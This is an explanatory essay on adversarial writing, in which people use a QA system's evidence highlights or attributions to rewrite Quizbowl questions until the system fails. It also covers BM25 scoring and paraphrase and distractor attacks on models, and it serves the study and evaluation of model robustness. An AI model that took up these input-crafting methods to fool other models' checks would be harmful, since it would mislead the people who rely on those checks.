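# Using model interpretations to write adversarial examples for retrieval-based and neural systems

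## What does it mean to write adversarial examples with the help of a model's interpretations?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong although competent people get it right. Researchers collect these inputs because a model can score well on an ordinary test and still fail on questions that people find easy. Some researchers generate them with programs. Others ask people to write them, and a few show the writers the model's answer alongside a display of why the model gave it.

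*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool for writing questions that computers get wrong. One example is a trivia question about Puccini's opera *Madama Butterfly*. It opens with the heroine imagining the day when her lover will arrive by boat, and it names the aria in which she does so, "Un Bel Di". Later sentences mention a consul, a maid and a suicide, and only the last one names Puccini. A simple question-answering system can get the right answer from the aria's title alone. The tool marks that title in bright red, which shows the writer which words to change. The writer can remove the title and keep the boat, so that someone who knows the opera will still recognise the scene, and then check whether the system still gets the answer.

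Wallace and colleagues used the term adversarial writing for people composing adversarial examples while a model responds to their drafts. The target model is the one whose responses the writer sees and tries to defeat. An interpretation is any display of why a model gave its answer. It may consist of evidence, which is the stored text that the system matched to the input, such as an encyclopedia page or an old question, or of attributions, which are scores for how much each input word contributed to the prediction. Both can appear on the screen as highlights that look alike, but evidence highlights mark words that also occur in a stored text, while attribution highlights mark words that influenced the prediction. An interpretation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. An unfaithful one can lead a writer to change the wrong words.

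### Retrieval and neural systems

The system that recognised "Un Bel Di" is retrieval-based. It stores a collection of texts, in this case Wikipedia pages and questions from past trivia contests, and an index that lists the texts in which each word occurs. Given a question, the system looks up its words, scores the stored texts by how well they match (rare words count for more than common ones) and returns the answer attached to the best match. People can read the matching text directly, so showing the system's evidence takes almost no extra work.

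A neural classifier answers questions without consulting stored texts. Training adjusts its many numerical weights until it answers most of its practice questions correctly; Wallace and colleagues used about 70,000 questions with 13,500 possible answers. The trained network turns each word of a new question into a list of numbers, combines these lists through several layers of arithmetic, and scores every possible answer. Because no step produces a readable passage, anyone who wants to know why the network chose *Madama Butterfly* has to compute attributions separately and ask whether they are faithful.

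### Quizbowl

These questions come from Quizbowl, a contest that school and university teams play mostly in North America. A moderator reads a paragraph-long question aloud, and any player who knows the answer may interrupt by pressing a buzzer. Under the tournament rules in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption loses five. A team that answers wrongly cannot try again on that question. Players therefore weigh the risk of a penalty against the risk that the other team buzzes first. The buzz position is the point in the question at which a player or system first answers, and an early one usually means that a hard clue was enough.

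The clues have to run from hard to easy for the contest to reward knowledge. Wallace and colleagues remarked that a question on Paris that began "this capital of France" would only test reflexes. Writers therefore start with a clue that few players know and finish with a giveaway that nearly everyone knows.

But they judge difficulty by what people find hard, which is a poor guide to what machines find hard. Few people memorise the titles of all the arias in an opera, but a computer can store them easily. In a simpler example from Wallace and colleagues, the word "martensite", which names a crystalline form of hardened steel, appears only in questions whose answer is steel. A player who buzzes on it probably knows some metallurgy, whereas a computer only needs a rule to answer "steel" whenever the word appears. Many answers have trigger words like this, and Wallace and colleagues thought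 this was why plain retrieval systems had been able to beat top high-school and college players.

Giveaways, by contrast, often rest on common sense or everyday knowledge, which Wallace and colleagues suspected made them easy for people and difficult for the systems of the time. An ordinary Quizbowl question may therefore be hard for people in the places where it is easy for a machine, and a good score on such questions is weak evidence of how the machine would perform without its trigger words.

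### Altering text by machine

Removing the trigger words automatically would take less work, but even a small edit to a text can change its meaning. Computer vision researchers make adversarial examples automatically by adding noise to a photograph. The noise is too faint for a person to notice and doesn't change what the picture shows, but it changes the classifier's answer. Text has no equivalent of this noise. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) illustrates the difference with a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880. Replacing Tesla's name with another and 1880 with 1881 leaves the sentence looking much the same but changes its claim.

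The nearest counterpart to faint noise is a paraphrase, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) presented one of the better paraphrasing programs of the period. This network takes a sentence and an outline of the grammatical structure for the new sentence. One part of the network expands the outline into a complete parse, and another writes a sentence to fit. Iyyer and colleagues trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs, which two of them had made earlier by machine-translating Czech sentences into English and pairing the results with the existing English versions. Crowdworkers rated 100 of its outputs and judged about 62% to be grammatical paraphrases and another 19% to be paraphrases with faulty grammar.

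Wallace and colleagues tried this network on Quizbowl questions. It could not handle whole paragraphs, so they fed it single sentences, and it garbled most of the long ones. To make the task easier, they then gave it only the shortest sentence of each question, often the final clue. Of 200 randomly sampled paraphrases, six kept all the original information.

The failures were mostly small. The network dropped "cyclical" from a clue that listed frictional, cyclical and structural unemployment. It reduced the German author of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* and a two-part *Faust* to the author of "the sorrows of mr. werther". It turned an elegy by Percy Shelley on the death of John Keats into an elegy on the death of Percy Shelley. The gap between 62% and 3% is partly due to the stricter standard, since a crowdworker might accept a sentence with one item missing from a list. The strict standard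 is right for trivia because names and titles identify the answer. A question that has lost them may have no answer, and then a model's mistake on it proves nothing.

Jia and Liang had avoided the problem by leaving the original text alone. They worked with reading comprehension, where a system answers a question about a paragraph, and they added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. Their program altered the question (turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign"), invented a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement that resembled an answer to the question but was about something else. They scored systems by F1, which measures how far the given answer overlaps with the correct one. When the program picked the most damaging distractor for each paragraph, the average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. With a single distractor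 picked at random, the models averaged about 47%, while human readers' score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. Even this method needed crowdworkers to fix the grammar of the generated sentences and remove those that contradicted the correct answer. It also tests for only one weakness, a system's tendency to mistake shared words for a real answer.

Automatic paraphrase has improved greatly since then. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from existing tests, and they discarded every rewording that failed automatic checks of its meaning. On two sets of factual questions, human annotators agreed with the checks in 97% and 98% of cases. Names can still cause errors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that 39 of 40 rewordings written by the larger GPT-4.1 kept their meaning when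 checked by hand. The one that failed was for a prompt with a unique correct response, such as the name of a particular country.

Studies using better paraphrasing also show that rewording a question is still enough to make many models fail. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 language models on machine-paraphrased multiple-choice questions, and most lost accuracy. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphraser to cause mistakes. It earned its full reward only when a second language model judged the new question equivalent to the original and the target model answered it wrongly. After rewording, GPT-5, the most robust model they tested, failed on about 10% of the simple factual questions it had originally answered correctly. When each question was reworded five ways, it failed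 on at least one version of 26% of those questions. These figures may be somewhat high, because the paraphraser was trained to satisfy the same automatic judge that later checked its rewordings, some of which a person might have rejected.

A researcher who wants only rewordings therefore no longer needs human writers, at least for short questions. But a paraphrase keeps every fact of the original. A human writer can replace the aria with another scene from the opera, or write a clue that makes sense only to someone who combines two facts.

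### From breakers to guided writers

Before anyone showed writers a model's reasons, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) organised a contest between people who build language systems and people who try to break them, which they described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. In its main task, systems classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The "breakers" saw the systems' predictions on a set of development sentences, then slightly changed other review sentences, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. In the organisers' example, "I love this movie!" became "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude system might classify as negative because of the word "mad".

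Four teams submitted such pairs for this task. For each of the six systems, the organisers multiplied the share of a team's pairs that broke the system by the system's ordinary accuracy, so breaking a good system counted for more. A team's score was the average of these six results. The teams from Utrecht and Ohio State, who designed their changes by hand, scored 31 and 29. A Melbourne team that used a program to choose and replace words, with some human checking, scored 19, and a company that generated its sentences with a neural network scored 7. Four teams are too few to tell whether the methods or the people's skill explains the differences, and the organisers found some of the teams' labels doubtful. Still, the results fit the view that people who understand the language find weaknesses that the programs of the time missed.

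These breakers worked without interpretations. They knew what a system had predicted for the development sentences but not which words had led to the prediction, and they learned how their own sentences had fared only after submitting them. They therefore had to guess which changes would break a system. The Utrecht team, for example, changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain", reasoning that pain can be praise in a film review. The change broke two of the six systems, both of which relied on counts of words and short phrases.

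Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2018) changed both conditions in a workshop paper, also titled *Trick Me If You Can*, that preceded the longer study. Their writers saw the target model's guesses and its evidence as they worked and could revise a question until the model failed. The writers also came from a different group, the Quizbowl community, whose members already write thousands of questions a year and have their own reasons to avoid overused clues. The workshop paper reported 651 questions; the longer study had 807, from 85 writers. The project's web page, QANTA's *Adversarial Writing of Quiz Bowl Questions*, now offers about 1,000. Gor and colleagues drew on the approach for the questions in their 2026 tournaments. On those questions, the teams' AI partners, built from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy.

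In that first round, the writers worked only against the retrieval system and saw no output from a neural model. Wallace and Boyd-Graber chose the retrieval system because they could extract a meaningful account of its reasoning. It is unclear which kind of model a writing tool should expose. A retrieval system can show its evidence, but the models that most need testing are neural, and for those the tool would have to rely on attributions. It is also unclear whether exposing a model's reasons helps at all, because Wallace and Boyd-Graber did not compare their writers with others who saw only the model's answers. Skilled question writers might have beaten the system from the answers alone.

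## How does a writer use the display to defeat the system?

Wallace and colleagues included excerpts from the writers' edit logs in the final version of their study, published in 2019. The tool had recorded each question as its writer revised it, so the logs show which words the writer changed and what answer the system returned. By then the project had run a second round, in which writers worked against either the retrieval system or a neural model. In total, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural model.

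### The writing screen

A writer first chose an answer from those in the system's training questions, so the system always had some chance of getting the question right. The writer then typed the question into a box at the upper right of the screen. On the left, the tool listed the system's five best guesses in order. If the top guess was correct, the tool also showed where in the question the system first reached it. Below the draft, a panel labelled "Evidence" highlighted the words that mattered most to the prediction, based on text matches for the retrieval system and attributions for the neural model. All of this updated as the writer typed, so the writer could replace one word and see the effect at once.

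Writers aimed to make the system answer wrongly or, failing that, to delay its correct answer as long as possible. Delay counted as success because the writers wanted ordinary Quizbowl questions, which end with a giveaway. It is hard to find a giveaway that no earlier question has used for a popular answer such as Australia or the Suez Canal, so Wallace and colleagues expected the systems to get many questions right by the last line. A writer could more realistically keep the system from answering on the earlier clues, where Quizbowl players usually buzz.

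Wallace and colleagues offered prizes for questions that they later used in live matches between people and computers. They set no time limit, and a writer who could not beat the system could give up and submit the question anyway. Some questions in the collection are therefore ones that the target model could answer. The University of Maryland's news release *Seeing How Computers “Think” Helps Humans Stump Machines* (2019) overstates the result by calling all 1,213 questions in the collection "computer-stumping".

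### A question about Brahms

Wallace and colleagues illustrate how someone might use the tool with the start of a question about Johannes Brahms. The writer begins by stating that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces on which the composer based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system has the right answer by the sixth word, "composer", before it reaches the title of the work.

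This is a good opening by Quizbowl's usual standards. Pohl was a music historian and archivist in Vienna, and a player who recognises his name probably knows a lot about Brahms. But the name also appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, which the system has stored, and the display shows the writer the match.

The writer now identifies Pohl by his job instead of his name. In the new sentence, the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein gives this composer a theme called "Chorale St. Antoni", which Ignaz Pleyel may have written. The system's top guess changes to Frédéric Chopin.

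Besides hiding a name, the rewrite dropped the title of Brahms's piece and added the theme's own name and the doubt about who composed it. The University of Maryland release gives a simpler account, in which the display highlights "Ferdinand Pohl", the writer replaces it with Pohl's job, and the computer can no longer answer. The English title stays in the question in that version. The next step of the longer account casts doubt on whether the substitution would have been enough.

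In that step, the writer adds a sentence about the composer spending the summer in Tutzing, Bavaria, and turning the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The system recovers and answers "Brahms" at "Variations on a Theme", before it reaches Haydn's name. So the writer gives the title in its original German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the system fails again.

Giving the title in German is a less substantial edit than replacing Pohl's name with his post as archivist. Someone who knows the piece in English will easily recognise the German title, because most of the words look alike. A system that matches exact words will find far fewer matches, since its stored questions and encyclopedia pages are in English. The edit exposes a real weakness in that kind of system, but it would hardly affect a present-day language model that reads both languages. Replacing Pohl's name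 adds a more lasting difficulty, because the solver has to know who held the post or recognise the story from its other details.

### What the logs record

The Brahms question is an illustration, but the paper also includes real edits by writers. One is from a question about conic sections, the curves made by slicing a cone with a plane. The draft asked for the shapes made by passing a plane through a "namesake solid" and ended by mentioning the ellipse and the parabola. The display highlighted both words. The writer replaced the phrase containing them with a formula, one-third pi r squared times height, and the system's answer changed from Conic Section to Sphere.

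The highlights showed this writer what to remove but not what to replace it with. According to Wallace and colleagues, the model associated the new phrase with spheres, but the writer had to come up with that phrase unaided. The phrase also wrongly describes the formula as the solid's area, when it gives the volume of a cone. A player who knows some geometry would probably still recognize the intended answer, especially as an earlier clue mentions the hyperbola. But a writer watching the system's guesses can easily miss a factual error, and the tool cannot point it out.

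The answer to a second logged question was "ligand", a molecule or ion that attaches to a metal atom or a larger molecule. The question opened with a clue about BioLiP, a database that records how "these species" interact with proteins. The next clue was that some of "these molecules" can make a reaction favour one of two mirror-image products. The system then wrongly answered "Ion".

The writer then deleted the opening sentence, and the system's answer changed to Ligand. Wallace and colleagues call the deletion a mistake, because removing a clue had made the question easier for the model. The display highlighted "molecules", so the writer replaced it with "species", and the answer went back to Ion. A chemist would accept either word, so the change barely affected human players.

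Rodriguez (2021), in *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering*, a dissertation by one of the study's co-authors, reproduces the wording of both edits, which suggests why the answer moved back and forth. The deletion removed a sentence containing the word "species" from the opening, and the wrong answer disappeared. The later edit put the word back into the question, and the wrong answer returned. Chemists often refer to ions as species, and the model may have learned that association. This is a guess, because the deletion removed other words too, but it points to a risk for writers. A highlight explains the system's current answer. The highlighted words are the ones to change while that answer is correct, but once it is wrong, they may be keeping it wrong, and removing them can undo the writer's earlier work.

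It is unclear which system this writer was trying to defeat. The main text of the 2019 paper says that swapping "molecules" for "species" broke the retrieval system, but the example's caption says that it tricked the neural model. Rodriguez repeats both statements. The highlight on "molecules" may have marked either a match with a stored text or a high attribution score. The example shows a writer making good use of a highlight, but it isn't evidence in favour of either kind of highlight.

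Following the highlights did not always work. One writer working against the neural model replaced highlighted phrases in a question about the politician Huey Long, failed to change the answer and gave up. Wallace and colleagues say that directly editing the highlighted words "often" produces an adversarial example, but they don't say how often, or how that compares with editing other words. Researchers could count this from the full edit histories, which QANTA offers for download.

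### Six tactics

To find out what made the questions hard, Wallace and colleagues read the edit logs of 100 randomly chosen questions and sorted the questions by tactic. Many involved more than one tactic, so the shares add up to 116%.

| Tactic | Share of the sample | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | Rewords a clue that the system has seen |
| Novel clues | 26% | Adds a fact missing from the system's training texts |
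| Multi-step reasoning | 25% | Makes the solver work out something else on the way to the answer |
| Composing seen clues | 15% | Describes the answer through its links to other people, places or events |
| Entity-type distractors | 7% | Hints at the wrong kind of answer |
| Logic and calculation | 5% | Requires arithmetic or a logical operation |

The sorting recorded what kind of difficulty each question posed but not where the writer got the idea, so how much the highlights contributed to each tactic is a matter of judgement. The percentages also have a narrower basis than the 2019 paper implies. The 2018 version by Wallace and colleagues gives the same six figures, and it covered only the 807 questions written against the retrieval system. The figures are therefore probably little guide to how people wrote against the neural model.

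Highlights are most obviously useful for paraphrasing. If the display highlights a familiar phrase, the writer knows what to reword. The neural model correctly answered suicide when a training question asked for the sociological phenomenon of "taking of one's own life", but it answered Arthur Miller when a writer asked for a "self-inflicted method of death". Another example, from the University of Maryland release, is "leap from a precipice" in place of "jump from a cliff". Finding other words that people will still understand takes a feel for language but not much specialist knowledge.

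Novel clues depend far more on what the writer has read. A question about Lillian Hellman's play *The Little Foxes* mentioned a critic who praised its historical accuracy because it got the price of a dozen eggs right. The display could not have supplied that detail. At most, it could show that the system had found nothing to match in the new clue. A clue can also be new to the system but familiar to almost everyone else. In their workshop paper, Wallace and colleagues give the example of a man who appears on the one-dollar bill.

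Mistakes on novel clues reveal less about a system's grasp of language than other failures do, because the system may never have seen the fact. The 2018 version by Wallace and colleagues set these questions aside for that reason. But a new clue can also interfere with an old one. The neural model could answer a question about Tiananmen Square from a mention of the *World Economic Herald*, a Shanghai newspaper, until the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving". That is a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders that runs from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. Wallace and colleagues found that the retrieval system largely ignored such additions.

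When writers used reasoning, they could keep the familiar words and ask about something else. One multi-step clue identified a man only by the building that honours him, where the crowd heard the "I Have a Dream" speech. A solver has to get from the speech to the Lincoln Memorial and from there to Abraham Lincoln. The neural model answered Martin Luther King Jr. Anyone who tried the phrase "I Have a Dream" in the tool could have seen King among the guesses and realised that the phrase would mislead the model, but they would have had to think of the link through the memorial themselves.

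The question about Tecumseh, the Native American leader, is an example of composing seen clues. Its clues were that he died at the Battle of the Thames and suffered a setback when his brother Tenskwatawa began to lose influence over their tribe. A training question also mentioned Tecumseh's death in that battle, but its answer was the battle. To use the fact, a system has to treat the battle as a clue to the man. The neural model answered with another battle, Tippecanoe. Here the stored text may be more useful to a writer than the highlights, because an old question about one subject can contain material for a question about another.

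Some questions required logic or calculation. One writer asked for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The training data mentioned 300 Spartans, so the answer is 450, but the neural model answered with the Battle of Thermopylae. Another question described a man who lives at 221B Baker Street and is not Sherlock Holmes (the answer is the television doctor Gregory House). The display could confirm that "Spartans" and "Thermopylae" led the system to the battle, but the idea of adding 150 had to come from the writer.

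Distractors work because a question-answering system has to determine, explicitly or not, what type of answer a question calls for. One question about Bill Clinton began by saying that he was edited into the film *Contact*, which makes him sound like an actor. It then mentioned that he played the saxophone on *The Arsenio Hall Show*. The neural model had seen that clue in training but still answered Don Cheadle. A writer using this tactic will probably learn more from the list of guesses than from the highlights, because a list filling up with actors shows that the misdirection is working.

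On this reading, a writer could see from the display which clues to disguise and whether bait was working, but the harder tactics came mostly from people who knew a great deal and enjoyed setting traps. That fits the choice of Quizbowl writers for the job. Crowdworkers without that background could have reworded a highlighted phrase, but few would have thought of the eggs in *The Little Foxes*.

### Traces in the finished questions

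The finished questions support part of this account. Wallace and colleagues measured how much of each question's wording had also appeared in training questions with the same answer. For named people, places and works, the share was 46% in ordinary questions, 35% in questions written against the retrieval system, and 44% in those written against the neural model. This pattern is what one would expect if the retrieval system's highlights kept leading writers to names like Pohl's. But experienced writers who already knew that names give answers away could have produced the same drop, so the drop alone cannot show that the highlights were responsible.

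The rest of the vocabulary changed much less. Across both sets of adversarially written questions, 40% of single words had appeared in training questions with the same answer, compared with 37% in ordinary questions. Pairs of adjacent words also overlapped slightly more. Paraphrase may have been the most common tactic, but the writers evidently used it on selected phrases and kept much of the familiar wording.

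The writers' answers had an average of 14.9 training questions each, compared with 16.9 for the ordinary test questions, so their results did not come from choosing obscure answers. The adversarially written questions were shorter, at about 107 words compared with 134, and contained fewer names, but names made up roughly the same proportion of the text. The questions also covered a wide range of subjects. In a sample of 100, 22% were about history, 18% about literature and 17% about science.

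### What the writers found useful

Wallace and colleagues also interviewed writers who came to the live matches. Several agreed that the tool's most useful feature was identifying stock clues, facts that question writers use again and again. Good writers already try to avoid these because they reward players who have studied old questions over those who know the subject, but it is hard to keep track of the clues in thousands of earlier questions.

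One interviewee wrote a question about the Congress of Vienna, the conference that redrew the map of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars. The model immediately recognised a clue about Kraków becoming a free city. The writer hadn't thought of this as a stock clue, and a historian might well consider it a fairly obscure detail of the settlement.

This is the best evidence in the interviews that the tool showed writers something they didn't know. It is weaker evidence for the highlights, because the system's early correct answer would already have pointed to the Kraków clue, and a plain search of past questions would have shown how common it was. The interviewees had also cared enough about the project to attend its events, and they were looking back on their own work. Writers who found the display confusing or gave up early may have had a different opinion of it.

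Jordan Brownstein, another interviewee, is a national champion and one of the best active players. He felt that computers did better on questions that referred directly to battles or poetry, and that differences in style between writers made questions harder for computers. Wallace and colleagues point out that the evidence panel encourages such differences, because writers can see how others have phrased a clue and phrase it differently.

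The workshop paper by Wallace and colleagues reports that tournament writers found the process helpful for producing original questions, which is useful whether or not a writer cares about defeating a computer. It also reports that a few of them planned to use their submissions at an upcoming tournament.

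## Why does a retrieval system explain itself so clearly, and what does that clarity cost?

In the Brahms question, the system could match Pohl's name because the name appears in one of its stored texts. This kind of retrieval system scores each stored text by adding up a number for every question word the text contains. Anyone can explain its answer by looking at those numbers.

### The index and the formula

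The system finds its texts through an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word and how often the word appears in each one. The list for "Pohl" may be very short, while the list for "the" covers nearly the whole collection. To answer a question, the system needs only the lists for the question's words and can ignore documents that appear on none of them.

In *What can AI do for me?* (2019), Feng and Boyd-Graber used a Quizbowl system of this type, built on the search engine Elasticsearch. They say it relies mainly on tf-idf, a family of scores that combine a word's frequency in a document with its rarity across the collection. The best known of these scores is BM25, the default in Lucene, the software library that Elasticsearch uses. *Quizbowl* (2019), a longer account of systems for the game, mentions trials with several BM25 settings.

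For a question word w and a document D, BM25 awards

points(w, D) = IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

where

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The document's score is the sum of these points over the words in the question. In the first line, f is the number of times w occurs in D, L is the length of D in words, and A is the average document length in the collection. In the second line, N is the number of documents in the collection, n is the number that contain w, and ln is the natural logarithm. The system's builder chooses k₁ and b. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), which gives the formula in this form, sets them to 1.2 and 0.75.

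IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for rare words. The rest of the first line adjusts for repetition and length. In a document of average length, a word that occurs once scores its IDF. A second occurrence raises the score to 1.375 times the IDF, and further repetition can't raise it above 2.2 times. In a document of twice the average length, a single occurrence scores 0.71 times the IDF, because long documents contain more words of every kind.

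None of these quantities depends on the other words in the question. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) uses this fact to speed up searching. Its program calculates the points for each word in each document in advance, so when someone asks a question it only has to look up the right numbers and add them. Most of the numbers are zero, because most words are missing from most documents. A full table for two million documents and 200,000 words would take 1.6 terabytes of memory, so the program stores only the nonzero entries.

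### A worked example

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 10 contain "Pohl" and 5,000 contain "composer". The page on Brahms has average length and contains each word once. The page on Chopin also has average length and contains "composer" once, but it does not contain "Pohl".

The IDF of "Pohl" is ln(1 + 99,990.5 / 10.5), or about 9.16. For "composer" it is ln(1 + 95,000.5 / 5,000.5), or about 3.00. The scores below are for a question that contains both words and nothing else that matches either page.

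| Question word | Brahms page | Chopin page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl | 9.16 | 0 | 9.16 |
| composer | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Total | 12.16 | 3.00 | 9.16 |

If the writer deletes "Pohl", the Brahms page loses 9.16 points and the two pages tie at 3.00, so any small difference can decide the answer. For instance, if the Chopin page had used "composer" twice, it would have 4.12 points and would win. That repetition could not have mattered while "Pohl" was in the question, because repeating "composer" any number of times can add at most 6.6 points to a page's score.

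Versions of BM25 differ slightly. Lù's version omits the factor k₁ + 1, which would reduce the two weights to 4.16 and 1.36. The ranking would stay the same because every score would shrink in the same proportion.

The formula also shows which edits are useless. BM25 counts words and ignores their order, so rearranging a sentence doesn't change the score. Many systems also reduce words to a common stem before counting them. In an example from the Elasticsearch guide *How highlighters work internally*, "foxes" and "fox" share one entry, so replacing one with the other wouldn't change the score either.

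### Why a highlight can mislead

Each word's share of a document's score is exact, but the system's answer depends on which document scores highest. In the example, "composer" contributes a quarter of the Brahms page's score but none of its lead, because the other page gains the same number of points from the word. If a writer deleted "composer" and kept "Pohl", the Brahms page would score 9.16 and the other page zero, so the lead would still be 9.16.

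A highlighter doesn't necessarily show this. Wallace and colleagues used Elasticsearch's highlighting feature for their retrieval system and said it scores the importance of words. According to Elastic, the highlighter takes a question and the text of one document, picks out the best excerpts and puts the same tags around every matching word. One version chooses excerpts by how many different question words each contains. Every word is worth one point by default, so "composer" would count as much as "Pohl". Another version chooses excerpts with BM25 but still tags all the matches alike.

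Words that favour a rival are even harder to spot. If the question contained a word found only on the Chopin page, that word would narrow Brahms's lead, but a highlighter that marks matches with the Brahms page would miss it. Feng and Boyd-Graber's display had this limitation because it highlighted words for the top guess only. It also printed a score beside each guess, and they observed that a large gap between the first two usually meant a confident prediction. In one example, the Congo River led the Zambezi by 0.199 to 0.112. A writer could see from these scores how far ahead the top guess was, but not which words had produced the lead.

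*Explainable Information Retrieval*, a survey by Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), distinguishes between explaining one document's score and explaining why a system prefers one document to another. Someone trying to change an answer needs the second kind, and Elasticsearch can supply the figures for it. Elastic's *Explain API* documents a command that prints the full calculation for a question and a single document, including the IDF and the counts behind it. A writing tool could run the command on the two leading documents and subtract one document's points from the other's, word by word.

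Without that subtraction, a writer has to find the decisive words by trial and error. A writer who deleted "composer" would see at once that Brahms was still the top answer. In a short sentence, trying each highlighted word would soon lead to "Pohl". It would take longer in a 100-word question, where several rare names might each be enough to keep the top answer unchanged.

### Why the first writers faced a retrieval system

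In the 2018 version of *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the need for clear interpretations "drove our use of an IR [information retrieval] system".

Feng and Boyd-Graber faced the same choice when they tested whether interpretations help people answer questions with a computer teammate. They chose the Elasticsearch system because its score is linear, a weighted sum of the input's features, so the weights themselves are the explanation. They argued that every method of interpreting a neural network is an approximation and so cannot be completely faithful to the model.

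Known weights are a good reason for an experimenter to start with the simpler retrieval system. If a neural model's highlights fail to help people, the highlights may be inaccurate, or they may be accurate but hard to use, and the experimenter can't tell which from the result alone. Knowing the weights rules out most of the first possibility, but perhaps not all of it, because people saw highlighted words and excerpts, which only roughly summarize the exact points.

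The retrieval system was a more attractive choice because it played Quizbowl respectably, though it was not the strongest system available. Feng and Boyd-Graber considered themselves lucky that linear models matched or beat neural ones on Quizbowl. However, *Quizbowl* reports that the retrieval system's pattern matching often fails early in a question. The best Quizbowl system that Wallace and colleagues knew of, from the company Studio Ousia, combined neural and retrieval components with a database of facts.

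Quizbowl probably suits word matching better than most tasks do, because its questions are long and full of names, and their writers reuse clues. Web searches are short and often worded differently from the pages that answer them. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) compares several retrieval methods on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries and 8.8 million passages. A query scores 1 if the correct passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to tenth, and 0 if it ranks lower. BM25 averaged 0.183, while SimLM, a neural retriever, averaged 0.411. Choosing BM25 for its clarity on that task would therefore mean giving up more than half of SimLM's score.

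### What word matching teaches a writer

Even where the retrieval system performs well, its mistakes are mostly failures to match words, and a writer who works against it gets practice in causing them. Park and colleagues give the example of a query about when a pregnant woman's "womb" rises above the pelvis. BM25 misses the passage that answers it, which says "uterus" and compares the growth to blowing up a balloon. For a query about when "the fall" starts, BM25 makes the opposite mistake and gives a high score to a passage about the speed of falling objects, because "fall" occurs there several times.

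A writer can exploit both weaknesses with questions that are hard only for a word matcher. One example is the German title in the Brahms question. Another is the question about a man at 221B Baker Street who is not Sherlock Holmes, since BM25 gives Holmes's page the same points for his name with or without "not" before it. This is a problem when the questions are meant to test a system that handles synonyms and negation easily, because they may be no harder than usual for that system.

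Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses overlap. Park and colleagues picked out the 988 of 6,980 MS MARCO queries for which BM25 failed to place the correct passage among its first 1,000 results. On these, the neural retriever SimLM averaged 0.185, less than half its usual 0.411, so it still found many of the passages that word matching had missed. The drop doesn't prove that missing words caused the trouble, because some of the queries may be vague or difficult for any system. The queries also weren't written to defeat BM25.

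Neural systems can also rely on exact word matches more than their design suggests. Anand and colleagues describe a study of a search system built on the language model BERT, in which researchers removed words from documents and measured the change in the score. A few words, many of which also appeared in the query, accounted for much of each document's score. For a neural ranker of a different design, the most important words seemed only loosely related to the query. Defeating a word matcher thus seems to teach a writer more about some neural systems than others.

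The display also gives writers no reason to look for weaknesses that a word-matching system doesn't have. The clue "the history of shaving" misled the neural model, but a writer who tried a clue like it against the retrieval system alone would see little effect and might well delete it. Wallace and colleagues believed that writers could still produce difficult questions for neural systems while seeing only the retrieval system's output. They added that adversarial writing takes more effort than ordinary writing and that an example may need many rewrites.

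### Exact explanations in neural retrieval

Since about 2020, researchers have built retrieval systems that don't rely on counting shared words. A neural network reads the question and the stored texts, but the final comparison remains fairly simple. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mentions two designs that keep parts of the matching explicit. One gives weights to words, and the other compares individual words across the two texts.

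SPLADE, from 2021, is the best-known example of the first design, learned sparse retrieval. Its network turns each text into a list of weights over a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. The list can include words the text never uses, so a passage about the uterus may receive some weight for "womb". The system scores a document by multiplying the question's weight by the document's weight for each vocabulary entry and adding the results. It can store the document weights in an inverted index, as BM25 does.

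A writing tool could therefore show exactly how much each vocabulary entry added to the score. A writer who typed "womb" and saw that "uterus" added a large share of the score would know that swapping one word for the other was unlikely to help. But they couldn't be sure which of their own words had made the network add "uterus", because the network reads the whole question at once, and deleting one word may change the weights of all the others.

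ColBERT, from 2020, uses the second design, called late interaction. The network gives each word or word fragment its own vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. For every word in the question, the system finds the most similar word in the document and adds that similarity to the total. A display could draw a line from "womb" to "uterus" and show how much the pair added to the total. This may be the most natural display for a writer, because it starts from the words on the screen. But here too the vectors depend on context, so editing one word can change the other pairs.

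Dense retrieval makes one vector for the whole question and another for the whole document. DPR (dense passage retrieval) multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. This score is also a sum, and a tool could easily print exactly how much each product contributed. A writer might learn that the product of the 212th numbers added 0.03 to the score, but could do nothing with that information.

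| Type of retrieval | The exact shares belong to | If the writer deletes one word |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | Words of the question | Only that word's points disappear |
| Learned sparse (SPLADE) | Vocabulary entries, some of them added by the network | The other weights may change |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | Pairs of matching words | The other pairs and their similarities may change |
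| Dense (DPR) | Positions in a vector | Every number in the question's vector may change |

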